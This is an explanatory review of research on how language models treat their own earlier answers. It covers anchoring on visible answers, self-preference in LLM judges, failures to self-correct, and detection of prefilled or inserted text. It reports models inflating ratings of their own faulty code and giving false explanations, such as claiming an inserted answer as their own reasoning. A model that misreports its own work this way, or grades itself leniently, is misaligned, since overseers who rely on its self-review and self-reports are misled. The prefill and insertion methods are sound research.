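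Gemma overreacts to opposing advice, but seeing its earlier answer raises its confidence in that answer. Under opposing advice, its final confidence in its first choice was on average 0.30 below the Bayesian value when the answer was hidden and 0.09 above it when the answer was visible. The second result is close to the Bayesian value only because these two errors nearly cancel out. After subtracting the boost from seeing the answer, Kumaran and colleagues found that opposing advice still moved confidence twice as far as it should have.

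Models also overreact to new information in tests that don't involve advice. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), models chose experiments one after another, and their beliefs changed more than the drop in uncertainty justified. Most of the overreaction came at the first step, where the new data largely replaced the models' earlier beliefs. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found a milder problem in games, where models' updates were roughly Bayesian at first and became less so as the game went on.

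### Is the model just copying?

A model that copied its earlier letter without reconsidering the question would also change visible answers less often. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues switched to a task that Gemma always gets right, choosing the even number out of two. In one condition, they replaced its correct first answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the planted wrong answer 74.5% of the time, but its own correct answer only 8.8% of the time. A model that only copied would have kept both equally often.

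Gemma must therefore process the question again, at least when the answer is obvious. The latitude questions are harder, and the test doesn't show whether Gemma relies more on copying when it has little other information. Even on the easy task, Gemma kept the wrong number about a quarter of the time, although that figure includes cases with different kinds of advice.

Text in the context may outweigh knowledge stored in the model's weights, but this doesn't seem to fully explain why a model keeps an earlier answer it can see. Kumaran and colleagues invented 400 cities and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so the facts and the earlier answer were both in the context. Gemma still changed its answer less often when that answer was visible (17.2%) than when it was hidden (33.2%). The gap was 16 points, compared with 19 in the main experiment.

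An earlier answer can also affect the answer to a *different* question, which is harder to explain as copying. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) placed "Yes" or "No" in the assistant's turn as the reply to one question, such as whether chess is a sport, and then asked another question about the same thing, such as whether chess is mainly a hobby. In 22 open models, the first reply shifted the second in a direction that depended on the pair of questions, whereas copying a "Yes" would always have made another "Yes" more likely.

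Armstrong traced most of this effect to a single pattern in each model's internal calculations. The numbers a model computes at the word "Yes" differ from those at "No" in a similar way across topics as different as food and sport. Removing that shared difference left at most 17% of the effect in any model. In the models trained to follow instructions, removing a random pattern instead left at least 75%. The shared pattern could push the second answer in opposite directions in different models, and in one model changing the opening instructions reversed its effect. A small set of internal features can evidently make an earlier answer influence the next one, but those features don't necessarily represent a belief about chess.

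### Other models

Kumaran and colleagues found the same bias in three more models. They tested the two OpenAI models on a harder version of the latitude test, with the options much closer together.

| Model | Fall in answer changes when the first answer was visible | Rise in confidence | Opposing advice, relative to Bayes | Agreeing advice, relative to Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 19.4 points | 0.21 | 2.58 | 1.10 |
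| Gemma 3 27B | 16.7 points | 0.20 | 3.40 | 1.26 |
| GPT-4o | 15.3 points | 0.14 | 2.44 | 1.08 |
| o1-preview | 24.5 points | – | – | – |

OpenAI does not give access to the probabilities behind o1-preview's answers, so the researchers could not compare its confidence with Bayes' rule. A fifth model, DeepSeek's 7B chat model, scored near chance on latitudes, so they gave it a division task instead. On that task, it changed its answer more often when the adviser agreed with it (47.2%) than when the adviser disagreed (33.7%). Since it evidently could not use the advice, the researchers did not analyze its results further.

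GPT-4o's average combines very different results across conditions. With no advice, seeing its earlier answer reduced how often it changed that answer from 35.2% to 0.7%. With opposing advice, seeing the answer reduced the rate only from 87.9% to 83.8%, because being contradicted affected the model much more than seeing its own answer did.

These figures come from the July 2025 preprint. The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026 as *Competing biases underlie overconfidence and underconfidence in LLMs*.

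The models in that experiment are now old, but *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) comes close to replicating it with eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They asked each model 21 times whether the narrator of a short story had acted wrongly. For some stories, a model mostly gave one verdict and occasionally the other. Huang and Zhang then put one of the rarer verdicts back into the context and asked for a final verdict. On average across nine models, a model that ignored the visible answer would have returned to its usual verdict 79% of the time. The models actually did so about 33% of the time.

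The visible answers in that test included a short explanation, whereas Gemma's prompt had included only a letter. When the prompt included only the verdict, the models returned to their usual view about 42% of the time, so most of the effect remained without the explanation. Huang and Zhang used separate first answers to calculate what the models would do without a visible answer, rather than hiding the answer in an otherwise identical prompt. Their stories also had no agreed right answer. The results therefore confirm that a visible answer makes recent models less likely to change their answers, but not that it makes them overconfident.

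On a long arithmetic task, the effect was even stronger in some models. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash reversed at most 1.1% of their visible answers to the longest problems they were given, although independent attempts would have disagreed 27% to 41% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 reversed up to 26% of its visible answers on long problems.

### When it is reasonable to keep an earlier answer

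Seeing its earlier answer gave Gemma no good reason to become more confident in the latitude experiment. Gemma had answered without written reasoning, so its choice of b depended only on the question, its weights and a random draw between a and b. The question and weights were still available the second time, so the visible letter added only the result of the draw. An observer who didn't know Gemma's probabilities could learn something from that result, but Gemma could compute them again. When it did so without seeing the letter or any advice, its confidence was almost exactly the same as at first. With the letter visible, its confidence was 0.21 too high.

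A model that reasoned at length before answering can have good reason to keep its answer, even after it loses the reasoning. Suppose its careful answers to a two-way question are right 90% of the time and its quick guesses 70% of the time. It sees that it earlier chose b after careful work, but its quick guess is now a. If the two methods make unrelated mistakes, the probability that b is right is (0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7), or about 0.79, so the model should keep b. This could justify some of o1-preview's tendency to keep its earlier answers, since it reasons before it answers and the second prompt contained only the answer. But o1-preview could also reason again, and a second careful attempt should count about as much as the first.

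If models treated a visible answer as evidence of reasoning they can no longer see, an answer from a similar model should influence them too. When Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma that the first answer came from another model of similar size, seeing that answer made no significant difference to how often Gemma changed it. But the prompt also said that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which may have made its answer easier to dismiss.

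Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose that a model treats having given an answer as a sign that it must have been confident. That inference would be sensible for an answer the model chose, but they placed all four options in the assistant's turn, one at a time, so at least three were not its choice. Confidence in four competing answers should add up to 100%. Depending on the measure, it added up to between 198% and 315% when the answers were in the assistant's turn, and to between 135% and 243% when they were in the user's. Presenting the answers as the model's own therefore increased confidence that was already too high.

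One experiment, by Huang and Zhang, directly tested whether losing the earlier reasoning affects a model's next answer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra produces hidden reasoning, which developers can send back with the next message. The experiment compared the model's replies to a user's objections with and without this reasoning. On the six stories where its verdicts varied most, the model changed its answer in 8 of 360 replies without the reasoning and in none with it. The changes came from only three stories, too few to establish that the reasoning makes a difference. Whether or not it does, the visible answer alone was enough to keep the model from changing its answer almost every time.

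Keeping the first answer can also be better than reconsidering it, even when the model has no good reason to trust it. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) found that models asked to rethink often changed their answers, and that their second answers were often less accurate overall than their first, sometimes worse than random guessing.

Visible reasoning gives a model something to check, but it can also make the model less likely to correct a mistake. Huang and Zhang replaced Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers to the arithmetic task with answers they had written. When these included every correct step, a user's objection raised the share of right answers Sonnet gave up by only 4 to 6 percentage points, compared with 17 to 32 points when they included just the result. Huang and Zhang then put an error into one step and carried it through to a wrong result. When asked "Are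 you sure?", Sonnet corrected 38% of these answers and gave up only 4% of the ones with correct steps. But it was still much less likely to correct a wrong answer with faulty steps than a wrong result alone, with a difference of 41 points after allowing for changes it made without any objection. On new problems, faulty steps again made Sonnet less likely to correct a wrong answer, while the benefit of correct steps was too uncertain to confirm.

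## Rating the same text as the model's own or as someone else's

A model shows self-preference if it favours its own text over text by others, as when the chat model prefers its own paragraph on free buses to the columnist's. The preference may be deserved, since the model's paragraph could be better argued. A model shows self-attribution bias if it rates the same text higher when the text appears to be its own. For example, it might give a paragraph eight out of ten when the conversation makes the paragraph look like its own work, but six when the paragraph seems to come from a stranger. Quality can't explain that difference, because the paragraph is the same both times.

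A model might favour wording that resembles its own, even in unlabelled text. It might also give higher marks to any text labelled "yours", whoever wrote it. A model could have either tendency without the other.

### Deserved and undeserved self-preference

Much of the research on self-preference starts from two papers published in 2024. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models could recognise their own summaries of news articles and tended to favour them, and that the preference was stronger when recognition was better. Further training strengthened both recognition and preference, according to *Breaking the Mirror* (2025), a later study of the same bias. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri proposed a simpler cause. As Khullar and colleagues summarise it, models give higher marks to text they find easy to predict, which includes their own. A model could therefore favour its own work without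 recognising it.

Neither account shows whether the favoured text was better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, using questions with checkable answers. Eleven open models compared their own answers with those of seven other models in maths, general knowledge and coding. Better models preferred their own answers more often, and were usually right to. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer in maths comparisons where only one answer was correct, that answer was correct 97% of the time. But when Qwen was wrong and the other model was right, Qwen still chose its own answer 86% of the time.

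For the many tasks with no answer key, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) estimates quality from outside models' scores. It counts as bias only the amount by which a judge scores its own text higher than those models do.

A judge that chooses its own wrong answer over a right one may not be favouring itself. A model that can't solve a problem will often mistake its own faulty solution for a correct one, and it might be just as likely to mistake anyone else's. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by rerunning four earlier studies with an extra comparison. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and measured how likely the judge was to vote for it.

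In the maths test, Qwen2.5-72B had an average probability of 54% of voting for its own wrong answer over a right one, compared with 34% for other models' wrong answers. Only the difference of 20 percentage points can count as self-preference, and it is based on only 20 examples. Across all 37,448 comparisons, 10.4% of the self-preference that the original methods would have reported remained.

No bias towards a model's own text remained in the news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues had used. GPT-4 was less likely to vote for its own inferior summaries than for other models' inferior summaries, by about 18 to 23 points. GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior in this test, so the result depends on its judgement. The overall figure was 10.4%, but the bias varied widely between models. Many small models showed none, while Llama-3.3-70B still favoured its own wrong answers to general-knowledge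 questions by 23 points.

Newer models can show a much larger gap. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked twelve models whether pieces of code would pass particular tests. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time, but it was about 20 times as likely to wrongly say that failing code would pass when the code was its own as when it came from an unrelated model. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and indistinguishable from 1 (no self-preference) for Qwen3 235B.

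The ratio of 20 probably overstates GPT-5's bias. When a strong model's code fails, the fault is likely to be one the model missed, whereas weaker models' code often fails for more obvious reasons. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persists when they control for difficulty, but unlike Roytburg and colleagues' method, the ratio does not compare mistakes on the same problem. On simple instructions such as "no commas", where faults are easier to see, GPT-5's ratio was 1.5, and the margin of error included 1.

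In Pombal and colleagues' tests, self-preference was much stronger when a judge chose between two texts than when it assessed one at a time. A majority vote among judges from five model families reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

### Changing only the label

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, eliminated differences in wording by giving ten recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the same 200 ready-made sentences. Each sentence described an event, character, setting or style for a story. Each model picked the 20 most useful for a single story, and did so 30 times. The models' selections differed enough that a simple classifier could tell which model had made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

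The same models then rated all the selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence, without being told which model had made each one. Seven of the ten gave their own selections a higher average mark. Much of this difference reflected quality, because selections by some models, such as Kimi K2.6, scored well with nearly every judge. After Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and left out two judges that gave almost everything similar marks, the models' average preference for their own selections was 0.003 points. With those two judges included it was 0.18, although a more cautious analysis of all ten found no significant preference.

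Chae and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that judges favour what is familiar, since each model's own selections should have been the most familiar to it. But Wataoka and colleagues' account is about predictable wording, and here every selection used the same stock of sentences. The result shows that a model doesn't necessarily favour its own choices, but leaves open whether it favours its own phrasing.

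In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues had the judges rate selections labelled either "your own selection" or "another language model". Half of the labels were false. The selections came in pairs, one by the judge and one by another model, which the judge had rated about equally without labels. The "own" label raised the average mark by 0.43 points compared with the "other" label, regardless of which model had made the selection. The true source changed the average by only 0.02 points.

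Compared with their ratings of unlabelled selections, six of the ten judges gave higher ratings when a selection was labelled as their own and lower ratings when it was labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 only raised its ratings for the "own" label, and GPT-5.5 only lowered its ratings for the "another model" label.

The "own" label does not always raise marks, though. When the same models rated research proposals on a ten-point scale, the label raised the overall mark by 0.20 and the novelty mark by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility mark by 0.12. Perhaps the label changes what kind of proposal the model expects, as well as how leniently it rates.

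### When the conversation implies who wrote a text

When a model reviews its own work, usually no label says who wrote it, but the text's position in the conversation implies the author. Khullar and colleagues compared ratings of text presented in a fresh context, text from an earlier assistant turn, and text the model had written earlier in the same turn.

They tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and their clearest results come from code. The models wrote patches (small changes to a program) to fix reported problems in real software. The researchers picked problems that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that many of the patches would be faulty. They then ran each project's own tests to see which patches worked, and asked the models to rate how correct the patches were.

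The AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measured how well the ratings separated patches that passed the tests from patches that failed. It is the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

| Where GPT-5 rated its own patch | AUROC |
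|---|---|
| In a fresh context | 0.99 |
| After an earlier assistant turn | 0.92 |
| In the same turn | 0.89 |

GPT-5 would rate a failing patch above a passing one in about 1 of 100 such pairs in a fresh context, and in about 11 of 100 in the same turn. It separated them less well in the same turn because it raised its ratings of failing patches more than its ratings of passing ones. Adding the same amount to every rating would not have changed the AUROC.

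Code by other models mostly doesn't show the same gap, as it should if the gap arose only because the prompt in the fresh context sounds more demanding. Claude Sonnet 4's ratings of GPT-5's patches had an AUROC of 0.99 even when the format presented the patches as Sonnet's own work. That comparison changes the judge as well as the author, but Khullar and colleagues also had the models rate one another's patches, and the increases were largest when a model rated its own.

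In a fresh context, GPT-5 and Sonnet gave GPT-5's faulty patches similar ratings, so GPT-5 did not rate them higher to begin with. This is some evidence against another possible explanation, that a judge is easier to sway about mistakes it can't see clearly and that its own mistakes are more likely to be of that kind. Something in the text itself, perhaps a recognisable style, seems to add to the effect of the format.

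Khullar and colleagues found that telling a model who wrote a patch changed its ratings much less than moving the model's own patch into its own turn. They showed models patches with security flaws in a fresh context and either told them that they had written the patch, told them that another model had, or didn't mention who wrote it. A given model's average ratings under these three conditions typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale.

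This result is closer to that of Chae and colleagues than it first appears. Their shift of 0.43 on a scale from 1 to 7 corresponds to about 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 10, and their shift of 0.20 for research proposals would be less than half a point. The remaining difference may come from the material. The promise of a set of story ideas is largely a matter of taste, so a label has more room to influence the rating than when the model judges whether a security flaw exists.

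Outside code, the evidence for self-attribution bias is weaker. On multiple-choice questions, the models rated every option, chose one and then rated them all again. They raised their ratings of the option they chose, much as choice-supportive bias would predict, but the effect was smaller and varied more between models.

The results were different for essays about moral dilemmas. Khullar and colleagues supplied the essays and asked ten models to rate how harmful they were. They describe lenient shifts as more common, but seven of the ten models were stricter on average when the essay appeared to be their own. Claude 3.5 Haiku was more lenient by 0.7 points, and Gemma 3 27B was stricter by 2.4. The models had not written these essays, so this doesn't conflict with the results for code, but it shows that putting a text in the assistant's turn is not enough to make every model judge it more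 leniently.

### Correcting a mistake without being asked

A model rates a text when someone asks it to. Ken Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* instead tests whether a model corrects a mistake that nobody has pointed out. In the simplest case, the question is what 1 + 1 is, and the answer supplied is "The answer is 3." Tsui put this sentence either in the user's message, for the model to reply to, or at the start of the model's own answer, for the model to continue. The model had not written the sentence in either case. Tsui measured how often it still reached the right answer.

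Claude Sonnet 4 did so for 99.7% of the simplest questions when the error was in the user's message and for 42.7% when it was in its own answer. Tsui measures the shortfall as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's text / accuracy with the error in the user's text),

which here is 1 − 0.427 / 0.997, or 57%. The 64.5% mentioned earlier is the average shortfall, across three sets of questions, of 14 open models that do not reason at length before they answer. The table shows these models' average accuracy.

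| Questions | Error in the user's text | Error in the model's text | Error in the model's text, followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions with a wrong answer | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| Word problems with a planted error in the reasoning | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder maths with errors that models had really made | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

As the last column shows, adding "Wait" after the error restored most of the lost accuracy, cutting the average shortfall by 89.3%. The models must already have been able to correct many of these errors. But the benchmark contains only wrong answers, so it can't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right one.

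The two versions differ in turn structure as well as apparent author. When a user writes "The answer is 3", the model starts a new turn, which is a natural place for a correction. A model that continues its own answer is in the middle of a turn and hasn't been asked to check anything. Tsui acknowledges that the test can't separate the effects of these two differences, and so attributes the gap to the model's role in the conversation rather than to authorship.

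Explicitly asking the model for a review may remove much of the gap. Song's test did this, and a fresh context had no clear advantage over a single review in the original conversation. A third version, which gave the reviewer a fresh context and the original request, scored 23.8%, no better than the other two.

The shortfall is also weak evidence of how many everyday mistakes a model would catch if it saw them as someone else's. Tsui collected errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and showed each model its own errors in the user's message. The models corrected between 4.3% and 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the type of question. They may have lacked the ability to correct most of the rest.

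### Why models leave their own errors alone

In July 2026, Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, proposed a mathematical cause. A wrong word changes the numbers that a model computes internally, and the change carries over into later steps. Petrova and Vejsiu describe each step by a matrix *J*, which turns a small change in the model's internal state at one step into the resulting change at the next. Multiplying the matrices for all *T* steps gives the effect of the whole passage:

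*F* = *J*₁ × *J*₂ × … × *J*ₜ, with *t* = *T*.

The spectral radius of *F*, written ρ, is the size of its largest eigenvalue. When *F* is applied repeatedly, a change dies away if ρ is below 1 and persists or grows if ρ is 1 or more. Petrova and Vejsiu argue that a model fails to correct its own errors exactly when ρ is at least 1, because the error then distorts the calculations that should detect it.

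The measurements fit this pattern. Two ordinary chat models had ρ values of 1.31 and 1.22 and shortfalls of 64.2% and 61.5%. Two reasoning models had ρ values of 0.81 and 0.74 and shortfalls of 9.8% and 7.4%. But with only two models of each kind, any other difference between reasoning models and ordinary ones would fit the results equally well.

The theory also assumes the difference it is meant to explain in Tsui's experiment. It treats the model's own error as a disturbance inside the model and the user's error as ordinary text. But in the experiment, both errors are text that someone else inserted, and the model processes both in the same way. If a large ρ hides one error, it should hide the other as well.

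It does no better with "Wait". According to Petrova and Vejsiu, a word like this prompts a correction if its relative effect on the model's internal state is greater than

(1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ).

For a ρ of 1.31 this threshold is −0.13, and since the effect can't be negative, any word should work. Petrova and Vejsiu call the threshold vacuous when ρ is 1 or more and say that training must first reduce ρ. But according to their theory, only models with a ρ of 1 or more have the problem, and "Wait" helps such models without any training. To reproduce Tsui's result, they set ρ to 0.95, a value at which the theory predicts no shortfall to reduce. In their proof, they also derive that the effect must be below the threshold but then conclude that it must be above it.

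Tsui's own explanation, that models have seen too few examples of an assistant correcting itself, fits the data better. He counted words such as "Wait", "But" and "However" in collections of text used for post-training. The typical example contained none in five ordinary collections, but 30 and 170 in two large collections written by reasoning models. A model trained on the ordinary kind learns that corrections rarely follow answers, so it continues from a wrong answer as if it were right, but the word "Wait" makes a correction likely to come next.

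To test this, Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections. The average shortfall fell by 76.0%. On word problems, the model's accuracy after an error in its own text rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. Its accuracy after an error in the user's text fell from 65.2% to 55.6%, which explains a small part of the reduction in the shortfall. More than 98% of the examples were unrelated to maths, so the model had probably learned a habit of correcting itself rather than better arithmetic. Reasoning models, which learn from many such examples, show little or no shortfall.

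The user and assistant labels themselves also affect the model's internal state. Tsui measured the average difference between Llama's internal state after an error in its own text and its state after the same error in the user's text. When he shifted the state towards the one for the user's text, accuracy on the word problems rose from 1.9% to as much as 31.4%, while a random shift of the same size gave 2.8%. "Wait" barely moved the state in that direction, so it must work in some other way.

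A missing habit can explain why a model doesn't volunteer a correction, but it is a less convincing explanation for GPT-5's ratings of its own patches, because GPT-5 is a reasoning model and Khullar and colleagues asked it directly how good the code was. It also wouldn't explain why the bias was strongest for code the judge had really written, even when other models' code was put in the same place.

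## Whether a model can tell its own words from inserted ones

GPT-5's extra leniency towards its own patches suggests that it can detect some difference between its own text and other models'. This ability affects what a model's consistency means, because a model can stand by its own words only if something in it distinguishes them from other text. If it treats every sentence in the assistant's turn as its own, then agreeing with its earlier answer is no more standing by its word than agreeing with an answer that a researcher inserted.

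A developer can label any text as the model's turn, so the label doesn't prove that the model wrote it. But the model can compare the words with its own predictions, which stay available while it processes the rest of the text. If it was about to write "pizza" and the next word is "haggis", it could later use that mismatch as evidence that the word was inserted. It might also judge by style, or notice that a passage makes no sense.

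### Lower entropy on its own text

Asvin G. and Lindsey looked for evidence in a model's probabilities that it recognizes its own text, regardless of what it reports. They measured entropy, the spread of probability over possible next words. Their main result is that entropy was three to four times lower on a model's own text than on text from elsewhere. For comparison, two equally likely words give an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). If one word has a probability of 0.95 and the other 0.05, the entropy is 0.20 nats, about three and a half times lower.

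Some of the comparisons behind this result are between different kinds of text. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat answers and 1.74 on web pages, which differ from chat answers in much more than their author. A fairer test used five models' answers to the same 20 questions, such as how vaccines work. Each model processed all five sets of answers, calculating its next-word probabilities at every point without choosing any words itself. Every model had its lowest average entropy on its own answers. If one model's writing had just been easier to predict, all five would have had their lowest entropy on that model's answers.

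The gap grew with model size, from close to zero at about 2 billion parameters (the model's weights) to between 0.1 and 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. The factor of three to four therefore can't hold at every size, although the paper's abstract suggests it does.

The base version of Llama-3.1-70B showed no gap on the same answers. That result is weak evidence by itself, because the post-trained version had written the answers that counted as Llama's own. OLMo-3 32B provides better evidence, because its developers released a version from each stage of training and each version read its own text. The base version again showed no gap. After training on example answers, a gap appeared, but only for text in the assistant's turn. After training on pairs of better and worse answers, it also appeared in the user's turn and in plain text, and training on tasks with checkable results widened it. The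 first two kinds of post-training used supplied text, so a model doesn't need training on its own outputs to develop the gap.

Part of the explanation is that a model becomes less sure after surprising words. The surprise of a word is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave it. In the example above, the likely word has a surprise of 0.05 nats and the unlikely one 3.0. If the model picks words according to its own probabilities, the average surprise is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 3.0, or 0.20, which is the entropy again. Another author's text will usually be more surprising than that. Asvin G. and Lindsey added single words of varying likelihood to a text and found that the entropy of the next prediction changed roughly as follows:

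Δ*H* / *H* ≈ *a* × (*S* − *H*) / *H* + *β*

Here *H* is the entropy before the word, Δ*H* is the change after it, and *S* is the word's surprise. The sensitivity *a* was similar in the base and post-trained models. The constant *β* was strongly negative only in the chat format, where the model became surer even after a word exactly as surprising as expected. When the researchers added the internal pattern for high surprise to the model's calculations, its entropy rose, which suggests that the pattern helps cause the effect.

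A model that works this way would make more confident predictions on its own text without representing that text as its own. The lower entropy shows that the model processes its own text and inserted text differently, but a separate test is needed to show whether it can report the difference.

### Comparing an answer with the plan for it

Asvin G. and Lindsey tested whether Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct could tell when someone else had written the start of its answer. For example, they asked it to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, but began its answer with the words "Haggis is". They told the model there was a 50% chance that the start of its answer had been inserted, and asked it to judge at the end whether this had happened. When the inserted text was short, the model reliably reached the right verdict on five of eight topics, giving that verdict a probability between 0.56 and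 0.99.

The researchers suspected that the model was comparing the answer with a plan. Post-trained models do seem to settle on a topic before they start writing. For each of the eight open-ended requests, the post-trained Llama named fewer different topics over 50 runs than the base version did. To test whether the model was using a plan, the researchers replaced its stored calculations for the user's question with those for a different question, which asked it to describe haggis. The probability of a "prefilled" verdict fell below 0.01 on four topics and to 0.16 on the fifth. When the model had chosen its own food, swapping in the calculations for the haggis question made it falsely report a prefill. This worked on all eight topics, though not always at the same point in the answer.

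The swap changed the verdict even when the researchers made it after the answer was complete, just before the model began to analyse what it had written. The model must therefore make the comparison when it gives its verdict, rather than relying on a result stored when the odd word appeared.

This reported recognition also does not depend on the surprise signal. The researchers split the effect of the swap into a part along the internal patterns for surprise and entropy, and a remainder. Adding only the surprise and entropy part left the verdict unchanged, while adding only the remainder reproduced the full effect. A model could therefore show lower entropy on its own text without being able to report which text is its own.

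It is less certain that the model is comparing the text with a plan. The stored calculations for a question contain the question itself as well as any plan for answering it. After the swap, the model represents the question as a request to describe haggis, so a paragraph about pizza would look out of place even to a reader with no plan. A mismatch with the question doesn't explain the original detections as easily, because haggis is a good answer to a request for a food. The model may have made those detections because "Haggis is" was an unnatural way to start.

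In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) showed Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence and asked which word came to mind. Lindsey replaced the model's reply with a random word, such as "bread", and asked in the next turn whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. Lindsey then repeated the test, but added the internal pattern for "bread" to the model's activations (the numbers it computes at each word) while the model processed the sentence. This time the model said it had meant the word and made up a reason why bread had come to mind.

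Lindsey repeated this with 50 random pairs of sentences and words. Adding the matching pattern significantly reduced how often Opus 4.1 called the word an accident, but only at layers (successive stages of the model's calculation) slightly over halfway through the model. Lindsey compared this with adding the pattern for an unrelated word, to check that the effect wasn't due to interference in general. Adding the "bread" pattern later, on the question about whether the model meant to write the word, did not have a similar effect. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest reductions among the Claude models tested, and many of the others showed smaller ones.

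The most informative detail is that changing the model's activations before the reply altered its verdict on "bread". The verdict must therefore depend partly on calculations from before the word appeared, as a check against a prior plan would require. But the added pattern might also make the sentence itself seem more closely related to bread, so that "bread" looks like a natural reply when the model works out afresh what it would have said. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy the sentence correctly, which shows that it could read the words but not that it found them unrelated to bread.

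A plan to say a word, if there is one, is only indirect evidence that the model wrote it. The model did not choose "bread", but still claimed it as its own because its altered activations matched that word.

### Replacing words while the model writes

*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) looks for an unprompted reaction instead of asking for a verdict, as both earlier experiments did, because models tend to say yes when asked whether they have detected something. The test replaces every "the" in a model's answer with an unrelated word as the model writes, and the model has to continue from the altered text. For example, an answer about the capital of Australia might contain "canoe". Each of 19 open models answered 100 simple questions with 101 different replacements, for 10,100 trials per model. Three of these models also served as a jury, which judged each reply by majority vote.

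The table shows some of the results. "Remarked" means the reply contained a comment that a word was odd or wrong, and "derailed" means the reply became incoherent, repetitive or stuck on the word. The last column shows the average rise in surprise over the eight tokens after a replacement, compared with an untouched answer.

| Model | Remarked on the word | Said that a word had been replaced | Derailed | Rise in surprise (nats) |
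|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 46% | 1.3% | 76% | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14% | 0.0% | 82% | 0.38 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 13% | 0.0% | 97% | 0.54 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 3% | 0.0% | 82% | 0.40 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 1% | 0.0% | 79% | 0.06 |

Across all 19 models, between 1% and 46% of replies remarked on the odd word, but fewer than 0.1% said that a word had been replaced. Even the second figure is too high, because it includes a reply in which Qwen2.5-72B treated "Hammock" as a mistaken entry in its list of the days of the week and wrote that it should be replaced with "Sunday".

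When the models did comment, they usually gave an innocent explanation. Gemma 3 27B wrote that it had been trying to be playful. Qwen2.5-14B wrote that the mistake was in the user's question, and Qwen2.5-72B apologised for writing "Rowboat" when it had meant to write "That's all!" These explanations are false, but a slip or a typo is a sensible guess when a model has no reason to suspect that someone is editing its answer as it writes. The low rate of correct explanations therefore reflects which causes the models consider possible more than their ability to detect inserted words.

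Surprise rose in all 19 models, and Cetoli concludes that every model registers the tampering internally. However, a stray word like "canoe" makes the following words harder to predict in any text, whoever wrote it. The rise therefore shows that the replacement disturbed the models' predictions, but not that they represented it as someone else's. The size of the rise was also a poor predictor of what the models wrote. The model with the largest rise, gpt-oss-20B, remarked on the inserted word much less often than Qwen2.5-14B, whose rise was a third as large.

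### Asking which words someone inserted

Asking a model directly whether a conversation was altered can work if researchers also ask about unaltered conversations, which shows whether the model always reports tampering. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* with harmless preferences, such as whether a model would choose indie games or blockbusters. They kept only questions that a model answered the same way in seven wordings, then inserted text favouring the option it normally rejected.

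Claude Opus 4.5 reported the insertion in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where the text was inserted, and never reported one in an unaltered conversation. The rate was lowest when the inserted text was a complete earlier turn, which is the setup closest to the visible answers in Kumaran and colleagues' experiments. The rates were higher when the researchers let the model reason first or told it what signs to look for.

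A model can also reject inserted text without reporting that it was inserted. In 28% of the trials with an inserted earlier turn, Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference but still answered that it had written everything. After one inserted answer in favour of a neat lawn, it switched to a wildflower garden and explained the inserted answer as its own: "My first answer leaned toward what's conventionally valued." A researcher who saw only the transcript would think the model had changed its mind, although its preference had been the same all along.

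Opus 4.5's reports of inserted text depended mainly on the text's style, while its reversals depended mainly on the content. The model had written the inserted texts itself, on request. When another model reworded them without changing the argument, the odds that Opus 4.5 would report an insertion were 4.7 times as high. When the text argued against the model's usual preference, the odds of a report were only 1.7 times as high, but the odds of a reversal were 32 times as high. Most of the reports disappeared when the inserted text closely matched the model's usual style. For Google's Gemini 3 Flash, by contrast, the change of style made no detectable difference to reporting, but the direction of the argument did.

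Models also used clues unrelated to their writing style. GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim programming work as their own when it had succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Pro, shown a successful repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote, "I remember the whole thinking process." In other tests, the evaluation software had left hidden tags in some messages, and Opus 4.5 cited them as evidence that the text wasn't its own. Removing the tags changed how often it claimed authorship.

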